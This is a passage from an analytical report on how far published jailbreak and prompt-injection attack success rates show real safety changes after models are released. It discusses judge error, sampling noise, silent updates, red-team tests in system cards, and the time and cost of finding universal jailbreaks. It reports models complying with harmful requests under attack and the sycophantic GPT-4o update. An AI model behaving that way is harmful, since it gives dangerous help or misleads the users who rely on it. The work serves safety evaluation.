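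A third case involves a much larger change, though not in a safety measure. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to evaluate other AI agents, and measured how strongly the evaluator and the agents influenced each other. One of these scores averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs of the same experiment in June.

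The two results certainly differ, but eight runs on each date do not reveal the cause. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, since the protocol and the model name were the same. That claim is too strong, because a score of exactly zero in every run could also occur if the format of the answers changed slightly and the researchers' software no longer recognised them.

The recent figures closest to an attack success rate come from *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It reports how often the model served under one date-stamped name complied with harmful requests in a set of 100 prompts. Five measurements over twelve days gave compliance rates of 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%.

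With 100 prompts, a rate in the middle of this range has a standard error of about five percentage points. Chance could easily explain the difference between 35% and 39%, but not the fall from 57% to 19%. A figure published from the first day's results would have been about three times the rate on the last day.

However, the requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to companies that host models. The post found that about one refusal in ten on one route cited a numbered rule that did not appear in the logged system prompt, while none did on another route. The developer may have patched the model, a host may have added a filter, or OpenRouter may have sent the requests somewhere else. A user would have experienced the same change in each case, but only the first would be a safety patch by the developer.

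*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) repeatedly tested a deployed system for 30 days, using settings meant to make its answers repeatable. The paper reports that behaviour varied with time, as well as with the language of the request and the host that served the model. It does not attribute the variation to a patch, because its audit of providers' public documents found no complete link between a tested version and the one in service. The test is evidence that repeatable settings do not guarantee stable behaviour, but it does not establish how far an attack success rate can move in a month.

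Behaviour in long conversations may also change after release. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recounts that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The name was an alias, so a new snapshot may explain the reversal. Whatever the cause, a description of the model based on the first test would have been wrong two months later.

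Recent evidence is thin because few studies from 2025 or 2026 repeat the same attacks on the same named model and publish both rates. Most studies that retest a model under the same name measure refusals, moral judgments or other behaviour rather than jailbreaks, and the LessWrong post covers only one model name through one service. The detailed before-and-after rates for jailbreaks still come mostly from 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than the models now in use.

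Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write that existing methods of auditing a model behind an API are too expensive to use regularly, so updates go largely unmonitored. Repeating the full test by Shen and colleagues would mean collecting and judging 107,250 responses each time.

### Before and after a known change

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty because they know when they changed a safeguard and can run the same attacks with and without it. Anthropic did this in August 2025, when it began a trial of an extension that lets Claude operate the Chrome browser. Across 123 test cases covering 29 prompt injection scenarios, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new safeguards and in 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the rate fell from 35.7% to 0%.

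These results link a change to its effect more firmly than any of the outside studies do. But Anthropic designed both the attacks and the safeguards, and 11.2% was the rate at the start of the trial. The comparison shows what the safeguards added at that time, but not what happened to users afterwards.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for the extension running Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, against an attacker that adapted its attempts. The difference from August's 11.2% cannot be attributed to a single patch, because Anthropic had changed the model, the safeguards and the test. Still, the November result suggests that the August figure overstated the risk to people using the newer version, particularly since an adaptive attacker is usually harder to stop than a fixed set of attacks.

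OpenAI also published before-and-after results when it updated GPT-5's answers in sensitive conversations. Both companies chose to report changes that had improved safety, and outsiders can't tell how many other changes they made with no published comparison. A collection of such announcements would therefore give too favourable a picture of how safety changes after release.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

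The update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable is the best-known change for the worse. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people and tended to confirm their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited such behaviour.

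OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it decided to release the update.

There is no attack success rate for this change, and one would probably not have revealed the problem, because the affected users were having ordinary conversations rather than trying to break the model's safeguards. A model could refuse every forbidden request in a jailbreak test and still encourage someone to stop taking their medication. Its attack success rate can therefore stay the same while it becomes less safe in ways the test does not measure.

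The episode is unusual because many people noticed the change within days and OpenAI confirmed both the cause and the reversal. In most other cases, researchers could measure a difference but had to infer its cause.

| Study or developer | What stayed the same | Interval | Change | Was a patch confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zaharia and Zou | 100 questions and one jailbreak | March to June 2023 | GPT-4: 78% to 31%; GPT-3.5: 100% to 96% | New snapshots confirmed; safety patch inferred |
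| Shen and colleagues | 390 questions and 55 jailbreaks | March to November 2023 | GPT-3.5: 68.5% to 10.3% | New snapshots confirmed; safeguard inferred |
| Takemoto | 390 questions and the method of attack | March to November 2023 | GPT-3.5: 77.2% to 51.3% with old jailbreaks; above 80% throughout with new ones | New snapshots confirmed; safety patch inferred |
| Liu and colleagues | Jailbreak tests | June 2023 to January 2024 | GPT-3.5 became more resistant, then less | New snapshots confirmed; cause unknown |
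| Chu and colleagues | 160 questions and two aliases | Every two weeks, with a change around 16 February 2024 | Most attacks became less successful on GPT-3.5; GPT-4 was steadier | New GPT-3.5 snapshot confirmed; safety purpose inferred |
| *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* | Prompt and dated snapshot | Days | Some results moved by more than 10 points | Change to the service inferred |
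| *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* | Questions and model version | June to August | Two questions newly refused | Change to the service inferred |
| *the name is not the model* | 100 prompts, one dated name and one router | Twelve days | Compliance with harmful requests: 57% to 19% | No; the host or the route may have changed |
| *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* | Test inputs and settings | 30 days | Behaviour varied | No; cause unknown |
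| Anthropic, Chrome extension | 123 test cases | With and without safeguards, August 2025 | 23.6% to 11.2% | Confirmed by Anthropic |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Model name | 25 to 28 April 2025 | More sycophantic; no rate published | Update and reversal confirmed by OpenAI; not a safety patch |

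## Did the model change, or did the measurement?

Two careful tests of an unchanged model can give different attack success rates. If a model's rate is 15% at launch and 8% six months later, the developer may have patched it. But the drop could also come from chance, a different judge, fewer attempts per request or the way the testers chose their attacks. Most of the outside studies that retested models could not rule out all of these.

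### Chance

Suppose that testers attack a model 200 times at launch and succeed 30 times (15%). Later they attack it 200 times again and succeed 16 times (8%). The rate has fallen by 7 percentage points, but each result depends partly on luck. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary between repeats of the whole exercise, is:

√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

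The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 1 to 13 points. The model probably did become more resistant, but the improvement could be anywhere from trivial to large.

More attempts narrow the range. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of 15 commercial models, used 2,006 single prompts per model. With that many prompts on both dates, the same two rates would give an interval of about 5 to 9 points. Conley and Chang advise companies to hold back a release if its results worsen by 3 points in the riskiest categories. They took that threshold from the widest margin of error among their 15 models, but each category contains only some of the prompts, so a 3-point change there could more easily be chance.

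These intervals also assume that the attempts are independent. Testers often try the same request several times, and a request that failed once is likely to fail again. Twenty requests tried ten times each therefore give less information than 200 different requests. In the example above, the interval would not have to widen much to include zero.

### The judge

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it recognises, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as successful attacks. If p is the true attack success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate a test will report, on average, is:

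observed rate = sensitivity × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

Suppose a model has a true rate of 10% on both dates. A judge with 95% sensitivity and a 6% false positive rate would report 0.95 × 10% + 0.06 × 90% = 14.9%. A judge with 80% sensitivity and no false positives would report 8.0%. Switching from the first judge to the second would produce the whole apparent fall from 15% to 8%, even if the model had not been patched.

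False positives matter most when a model is already hard to attack, because nearly all of its responses are harmless. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a safeguard for models that process audio, compared an automated judge with human annotators on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of the 186 responses that the humans considered unsafe, but it flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, a false positive rate of 13.7%. At that rate, a model that resisted every attack would appear to have an attack success rate of about 14%.

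If a judge makes errors at the same rates on both dates, it cannot create a fall by itself. Subtracting one observed rate from the other gives:

observed fall = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true fall

The judge in *SARSteer* would report about 85% of any true fall. This is a good reason to keep the same judge, but a judge's error rates also depend on the responses it grades, which a patch can change. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true rate of 50%. The judge grades 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it makes a different mix of errors on each, so it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

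*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different output style could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. An increase that large would cut the sensitivity of the first judge above from 95% to 71%, and its reported rate from 14.9% to 12.5%. A patch that changed only a model's tone could therefore look like a safety improvement.

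The gaps between judges can be much larger in actual tests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight types of attack on three small models with downloadable weights, using 50 harmful requests. A keyword check, which counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, put the success rate of one type at 96.0%. A trained classifier put it at 62.7%, and a language model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were put it at 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only restated the request in English.

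No simple conversion between these judges' scores would work. For another type of attack, the success rate was 0% according to the trained classifier and 37.3% according to the language model. Nguyen and colleagues did not have independent human labels for the responses, so they could not calculate how often each judge was wrong. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) found similar inconsistency between two widely used judges on a much larger set of almost 5.3 million responses, with biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models.

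*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and concluded that they did only slightly better than chance on average. The judges should do better in ordinary tests, because the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The result is still worrying, because a measured rate can rise or fall depending on how a judge classifies the ambiguous responses.

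The study suggests multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that humans also consider harmful. On the 500 responses in *SARSteer*, this would lower the judge's rate from 45.2% to 36.6%, close to the 37.2% that humans found. The correction requires human labels and would need new ones after a patch that changed how the model writes.

### The number of attempts

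If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study had compared two attack methods using the best of 392 responses to each request for the first and only one response for the second. The study reported success rates of 89% for the first method and 31% for the second.

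Published figures can lose detail as people repeat them. Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 included a chart of prompt injection results. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, reports that the chart gave attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* traces the figures to a Gray Swan benchmark for models that use tools.

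VentureBeat reported the same three figures as results for coding, but coding was tested separately, with a different attacker. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 gives a coding rate of 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% within 200 attempts, when the model used extended thinking, a setting that lets it reason at length before it acts. Anyone who compared a later coding result with VentureBeat's 63.0% could have wrongly concluded that the model had improved dramatically.

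The Gray Swan figures also show why the formula is a poor way to estimate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for one. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed about 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates are lower, most likely because some targets are much harder to attack than others. If, for instance, 37% of the targets resisted every attempt and each attempt on the other 63% had a 7.5% chance, the rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, very close to the published ones. Other mixtures would fit too, but any good fit has to include some very resistant targets.

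A patch that protected only the easiest targets would sharply lower the rate for one attempt but might barely change the rate for a hundred.

Repeating a request can work even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, which complied with none of them when asked once. They then sent each request 100 times with the same wording. At least one response counted as a success for 50% of the requests under their language-model judge, and for all of them under the keyword check. One of the researchers read the responses and put the figure at about 42%, using a personal, informal standard.

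More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that this inflates the results of attacks that generate many responses and keep the one that looks most harmful. One such attack in the study used as many as 10,000 attempts per request.

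### How testers choose the attacks

Many test sets consist of attacks that have already worked on some model. This makes the older model look weaker than a fresh sample of attacks would.

If 1,000 prompts each have a 10% chance of getting past a model's safeguards and testers try each one once, about 100 will succeed. If the testers keep only those prompts, the collection's recorded success rate is 100%. But if they try the collection again on the unchanged model, only about ten prompts will work. Real prompts vary in strength, so the drop would be smaller, but it would still happen without a patch.

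Testers can avoid this error by rerunning the old model instead of relying on its recorded results. A second bias would remain, because prompts that reliably succeed against the old model may exploit weaknesses that only it has. A newer model would resist those prompts more often than attacks designed for it.

Gray Swan reduces this bias by selecting attacks that worked on several models. This selection also favours strong attacks, so the resulting rate is higher than the rate for a typical contest entry. Models released after a contest still have an advantage if nobody has developed attacks against them. GPT-6 Astra may have had this advantage when Gray Swan tested it with contest attacks.

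Different attack sets may explain why two published results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted a benchmark on which attackers had a 20.0% chance of success against Sol within 15 attempts. The system card for GPT-6 Astra later gave 27.0% for Sol, also within 15 attempts. The test settings may also have differed, and OpenAI updated Sol in August, so the two figures alone cannot show whether Sol became less safe.

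### One model in two system cards

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 for the Opus 4.5 system card in November 2025, and Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives results for the same two models again. Some barely moved, while others changed completely. These are the rates without additional safeguards:

| Model and test | Opus 4.5 card | Opus 4.6 card | Reported change to the test |
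|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking, 200 attempts | 10.0% | 10.0% | None |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding, standard thinking, 1 attempt | 29.9% | 31.6% | None |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, extended thinking, 1 attempt | 0.0% | 28.0% | Stronger attacker |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, extended thinking, 200 attempts | 0.0% | 78.6% | Stronger attacker |

The rise from 0% to 78.6% came from a stronger attacker in the test. Opus 4.5 had resisted every attack in the original computer-use test, which therefore could not show any improvement in later models, so Anthropic and Gray Swan replaced the attacker. Anthropic still reports 0% for Opus 4.5 against the original one. The newer card explains the change, but without that explanation the two rates make the model look far less safe than before.

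The computer-use test also seems to be very small. Its published rates for 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the attacker had only 14 goals. If so, each goal moves the rate by about 7 points. With the original attacker and standard thinking, the rate was 28.6% for Opus 4.5 and 7.14% for Opus 4.6, which would be four goals and one goal out of 14.

Other tests changed in less visible ways. Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected grading errors in the tool-use benchmark, and Anthropic warns that the new numbers may differ from those in earlier cards. In the browser test, Anthropic cut the attacker's attempts from 100 per environment to 10. It also replaced the judge, a language model that it said might report false successes, with a program that checks whether the attack worked.

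Even a single run of the new browser test gives two different rates for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards. At least one attempt succeeded in 18.77% of scenarios, but only 6.40% of all attempts succeeded. Someone reporting a later test could call either measure the "attack success rate".

### A test that isolates a patch

Only the developer can do the cleanest test, which is to run the same attacks with a safeguard on and off. Anthropic did nearly this for its browser extension in November 2025. With the same attacker, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the new ones. Each rate came from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The difference between 8.0% and 7.6% could be chance, but the drop to 1.4% is much too large for that. This suggests that the new safeguards caused much of the improvement Anthropic reported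 that month, at least against this attacker.

Outsiders have to compare test results from two dates. They need to run the first test before the patch and keep the prompts, the judge, the number of attempts and the settings the same for the second.

Test settings can change a safety figure even when the model stays the same. Conley and Chang found that turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of attacks spread over several exchanges by 44.83 points. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handles harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. A launch test through the API and a later test on the website would therefore show an improvement even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

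The testers should also run an open-weight model alongside the commercial one, as a control. They can save its weights and run it on their own computers, so they know it has not changed. If its rate moves by more than chance would explain, something in the test must have changed, such as the judge or the software. The GPT-4 alias that Chu and colleagues tested alongside GPT-3.5 was a weaker control, because OpenAI could have changed the service behind it.

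Suppose the commercial model's rate falls from 15% to 8% while the control's falls from 12% to 11%. If whatever lowered the control's rate affected both models equally, the best estimate of the commercial model's own fall is 7 − 1 = 6 points. But the control also adds uncertainty. With 200 attempts per model on each date, the 95% interval for this estimate would run from about −3 to 15 points, so the test could not show that the commercial model's own rate had fallen. With 1,000 attempts, the interval would run from about 2 to 10 points.

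Running the test several times before the patch and several times after it would show how much the results vary from day to day, and whether the fall coincided with the update or had already begun. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that results for some models accessed remotely differed by at most 1 to 3 points between runs. It also reports that the success rate of a set of published attacks on OpenAI's GPT models fell sharply, to about 5% by June 2024, and attributes this to safety patches. That is plausible, because publishing the attacks gave OpenAI the exact prompts to block, but a failed replication can also come from a mistake in repeating the attack.

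Researchers can check for such mistakes by first reproducing the original result under the original conditions. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) did this for 30 published attacks, matching each original paper's requests, target model, attack settings and definition of success. The researchers had the original code for 22 attacks and only the paper's text for the other eight. They also ran attacks in a common setup, with one set of requests and a fixed GPT-4o judge, to make the results comparable. For a test that lasts months, an open-weight judge would be safer, because OpenAI can change the service that runs GPT-4o.

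Testers should save every response, not just the final rate. They can then have the same judge score the responses from both dates in one session, without telling it which are older, and ask people to label a sample from each date. The human labels would help catch a change in the judge's errors caused by the patch changing the model's style, which the open-weight control would miss. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often cannot repair a flawed comparison afterwards unless they kept such detailed records.

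Testing a commercial model repeatedly can itself affect the result. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions. A fall in the success rate could also reflect OpenAI's stricter safeguards for risky accounts. Where the provider permits it, running part of the test from new accounts on both dates would help distinguish a restriction on one account from a change that affects everyone.

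## Does a lower attack success rate mean that the model is harder to attack?

Suppose a careful retest confirms that a patch cut a model's attack success rate from 15% to 8%. The model now resists more of the attacks in the test, but it may be no better at resisting new ones.

Suppose two developers each receive a report of 20 working jailbreaks. One adds a filter that recognises those prompts and close copies of them. The other trains its model to refuse the underlying requests, however a user words them. Both models could score 0% in a static evaluation that uses the same 20 prompts. An attacker who wrote a substantially different prompt would probably get past the filter but might fail against the retrained model. The static evaluation could not reveal this difference, because it contains only attacks the developers have already seen.

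This is roughly what happened to GPT-3.5 in 2023, when old jailbreaks lost much of their effect but Takemoto's newly written ones still succeeded on about 80% of questions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem more generally in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

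### What the GPT-6 Astra tests can show

Astra is a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol rather than a patched version of it. But OpenAI trained Astra to resist attacks generated by its own attacker models, so, as with a patch, the question is how well that training protects against attacks it did not include.

For its static jailbreak test, OpenAI used attacker models, such as GPT-Red, to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models. It ran them on Astra alone, without classifiers. Half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. If Astra had learned only to recognise the attackers it trained against, it should have done badly on that half.

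The published scores combine the two halves, but they still limit how badly Astra could have done on the held-out one. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts. Even if the held-out attacker wrote every prompt that succeeded, Astra's failure rate on that half was only 2 × 2.7% = 5.4%, so it resisted at least 94.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of all the prompts, and therefore at most 11.6% of the held-out half. The same arithmetic gives these limits for the other categories:

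| Category | Sol: attacks resisted | Astra: attacks resisted | Sol, held-out half: at most | Astra, held-out half: at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 12% | 95% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 21% | 96% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 43% | 89% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 97% | 97% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 100% | 83% |

In biology, then, Astra must have resisted far more of the held-out attacks than Sol did. For cybersecurity and severe violence, the totals alone do not prove that Astra did better on the held-out half. It probably did, because otherwise the two models' failures would have to be split between the halves in very different ways.

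The size of the jump is less informative, because prompts written to defeat older models give a newer one an advantage. A held-out attacker may also write prompts that resemble those in the training data.

A model can also score higher on this test by refusing more requests of every kind. OpenAI says this may explain some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, which resisted 87.5% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. Astra shows a milder version of this in biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%.

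In OpenAI's multiturn jailbreak test, the attacker reads Astra's answers and adapts its strategy over several turns. OpenAI allows the attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is severe because a small chance of failure per attempt adds up over many attempts.

Astra did better than earlier models on this test. OpenAI says that the attackers were held out and "quite different" from those used in training. The static test also used a held-out attacker, but OpenAI does not say that it was quite different. The multiturn result is therefore better evidence that Astra's resistance extends to attacks unlike those in its training. But OpenAI derived these attackers from its own red-teaming exercises, and a model that withstands them for n attempts could still fail on the next one or against a more skilled attacker.

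The prompt injection result has the most impressive numbers but provides the least evidence about generalisation. In OpenAI's test of injections hidden in outside material, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. But the attacks came from GPT-Red, and OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red method to train the model. The same was true of the 0.05% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol.

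Gray Swan's test is a useful check because its attacks came from a public contest. The attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. The other test found a factor of 18, but the two count success differently, so the gap doesn't show how much protection failed to carry over. Astra's advantage did extend to attacks from outside OpenAI, but the remaining risk looks much larger than 0.21%.

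OpenAI separated old attacks from new ones more clearly when it red-teamed Astra with safeguards on. Its testers found no material loss of protection when they repeated known jailbreaks. The cybersecurity jailbreaks from earlier reports no longer led to a working exploit on the benchmark, and systematic variations of established attacks also failed to produce one. But when the testers searched for new techniques, they found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it is still testing the mitigations it put in place for these.

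So the protection covered the prompts OpenAI already knew and variations on them, but not every new technique. The testers had an advantage over ordinary attackers because they could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Four private red-teaming organisations, which could see some of the safeguards' blocking decisions, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

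### Measuring the attacker's effort

OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. An attack success rate on a fixed list does not measure that effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures it more directly by recording how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got forbidden answers about biological misuse. On the later one, getting such answers took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well. A static test that ran each attack on the system it was used against would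 therefore have shown little difference between the systems, although the later one took about 40 times as long to break.

Some of that difference may come from the second developer having blocked the public attack, but the measured time also includes finding a replacement. If that had taken 15 minutes, blocking the known attack would have achieved very little. It took hours, which suggests that the safeguards as a whole had improved. AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection at several companies, including safety training, real-time monitoring, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Because the comparison is between two systems, it can't separate the effect of patches from that of other safeguards.

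Progress also depends heavily on the kind of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also reports that jailbreak times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so even the longest times are how long a successful attack took.

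Davies calls the time it takes to break a model "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the experts' skill and on what they are allowed to see, and one lucky idea could save hours. Davies also says that his team developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. So if a new model takes as long to break as an old one did, its safeguards may have improved along with the attackers.

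The time needed to develop a jailbreak has not risen steadily from seven hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and new ones for GPT-5.6 often took only hours. But these were cybersecurity jailbreaks, while the seven-hour figure was for biology, and the GPT-5.6 testers had detailed inside information, so we can't conclude from these figures that safeguards have stopped improving.

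### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, has proposed measuring attack effort in money. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them automatically into new attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on four models in July 2026. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber harm.

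| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 guided by experts | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, says that the $14,000 is an estimate of what an attacker would probably have to spend with this toolkit, and warns that the figure does not certify either model as safe. No successes in 1,000 random attempts is statistically consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million valid combinations, so if their sample was representative, hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks could still exist among the untried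 combinations.

The test also excludes attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which makes it a large static evaluation. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI had found new ones in every round of its testing before the launch. Both results can be correct, because resisting low-effort combinations of public techniques is much easier than resisting experts who can see how the safeguards react.

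In the two weaker models, the areas where random combinations worked best were also where expert-guided attacks worked best, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten model-area pairs. A high attack success rate on this static test is therefore a good sign of a real weakness, but a low rate doesn't rule out that a more determined attacker could succeed.

### Do patches make later attacks harder?

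On an optimistic reading, each patch removes some of the easiest attacks, so the next attacker has to spend more time or money. If later versions keep the earlier protections, attacks keep getting harder. A developer might never eliminate universal jailbreaks but could still make them too difficult or expensive for most people to find.

The best evidence for this is in biology. The time AISI reported rose from 10 minutes to seven hours, and Astra resisted at least 95% of the held-out attacks in both biology categories. In a comparison by Timm and colleagues, expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. These comparisons are between different models, so they show that protection can improve over time more clearly than they show what any single patch contributed.

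On the pessimistic reading, most patches block known prompts but not the methods behind them. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have patched the exact versions that were widely shared. They think the underlying mechanism still works in a new prompt. Their results for Grok and Gemini fit that view, although they did not run the original prompts as a comparison. Cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.6 offer some support, since AISI still found new universal jailbreaks after OpenAI repaired the system between rounds.

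On both readings, new jailbreaks will turn up. The readings differ on how much harder each one is to find after the previous one is fixed, which a count of successful rounds can't show. If AISI's experts needed one hour in an early round and ten hours in a later one, with the same access, GPT-5.6 would support the optimistic reading, even though every round ended in a successful attack. If the time stayed at an hour, the fixes were mostly blocking individual attacks.

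Attackers may also keep their best methods out of sight. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that someone with a strong jailbreak may save it for a more capable model, because using it now increases the chance that a developer will discover and patch it. The argument rests on a simple model. Suppose the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every h months, while its value rises by one unit each time the capabilities of AI models double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then:

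2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The best time for an attacker to use a jailbreak is after a wait of Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, where h is the jailbreak's half-life and τ is the doubling time, or immediately if that result is negative. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year should wait about 13 months. If the half-life is under three months, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

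These results follow from the assumptions rather than from observations of real attackers. But if some attackers behave this way, the jailbreaks that developers see and put into static tests are weaker than the ones attackers hold in reserve. Resistance to known attacks would then overstate resistance to the most capable attackers. Under the same assumptions, rapid patching could push attackers to use their jailbreaks sooner, when the models they can exploit are less capable.

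Biology may be an easier area to defend. AISI notes that companies can block a category of requests more easily when it has few harmless uses. A filter that blocks a dangerous answer can work whichever jailbreak produced it, so it can protect against attacks that nobody has reported. In cybersecurity, defenders need much of the same help as attackers, so a filter that blocked all of it would also block legitimate security work. Developers therefore have to block a narrower range of requests, which makes it easier for attackers to use a new jailbreak to disguise a harmful request as a permitted one.

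Companies have built fewer dedicated safeguards for many other harms, and improvements in biology may not carry over to them. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal biology jailbreaks found in its predecessor, but expert-guided attacks produced as many or more universal jailbreaks in each of the other four areas.

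## What do system cards say about later versions?

A reader checking whether a launch figure still holds will probably start with the system card and then look for anything the developer has published since. OpenAI has published the most such documents. It has released separate cards for updated versions, added to and corrected existing cards, and reported new values for old models in their successors' cards. How much a reader can learn from these documents depends first on which parts of the deployed system the figures cover.

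### The layer a figure covers

OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests without its production classifiers, so a patch to those classifiers can't change the results. It also leaves out system-level safeguards when it tests for disallowed content. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the new GPT-5.6 Sol avoided disallowed sexual content on 91.4% of a set of difficult prompts, down from 97.0% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI says a separate safeguard is meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users, so users may have seen no more of this content than before, despite the lower score. The card has no figure for the model and safeguard combined.

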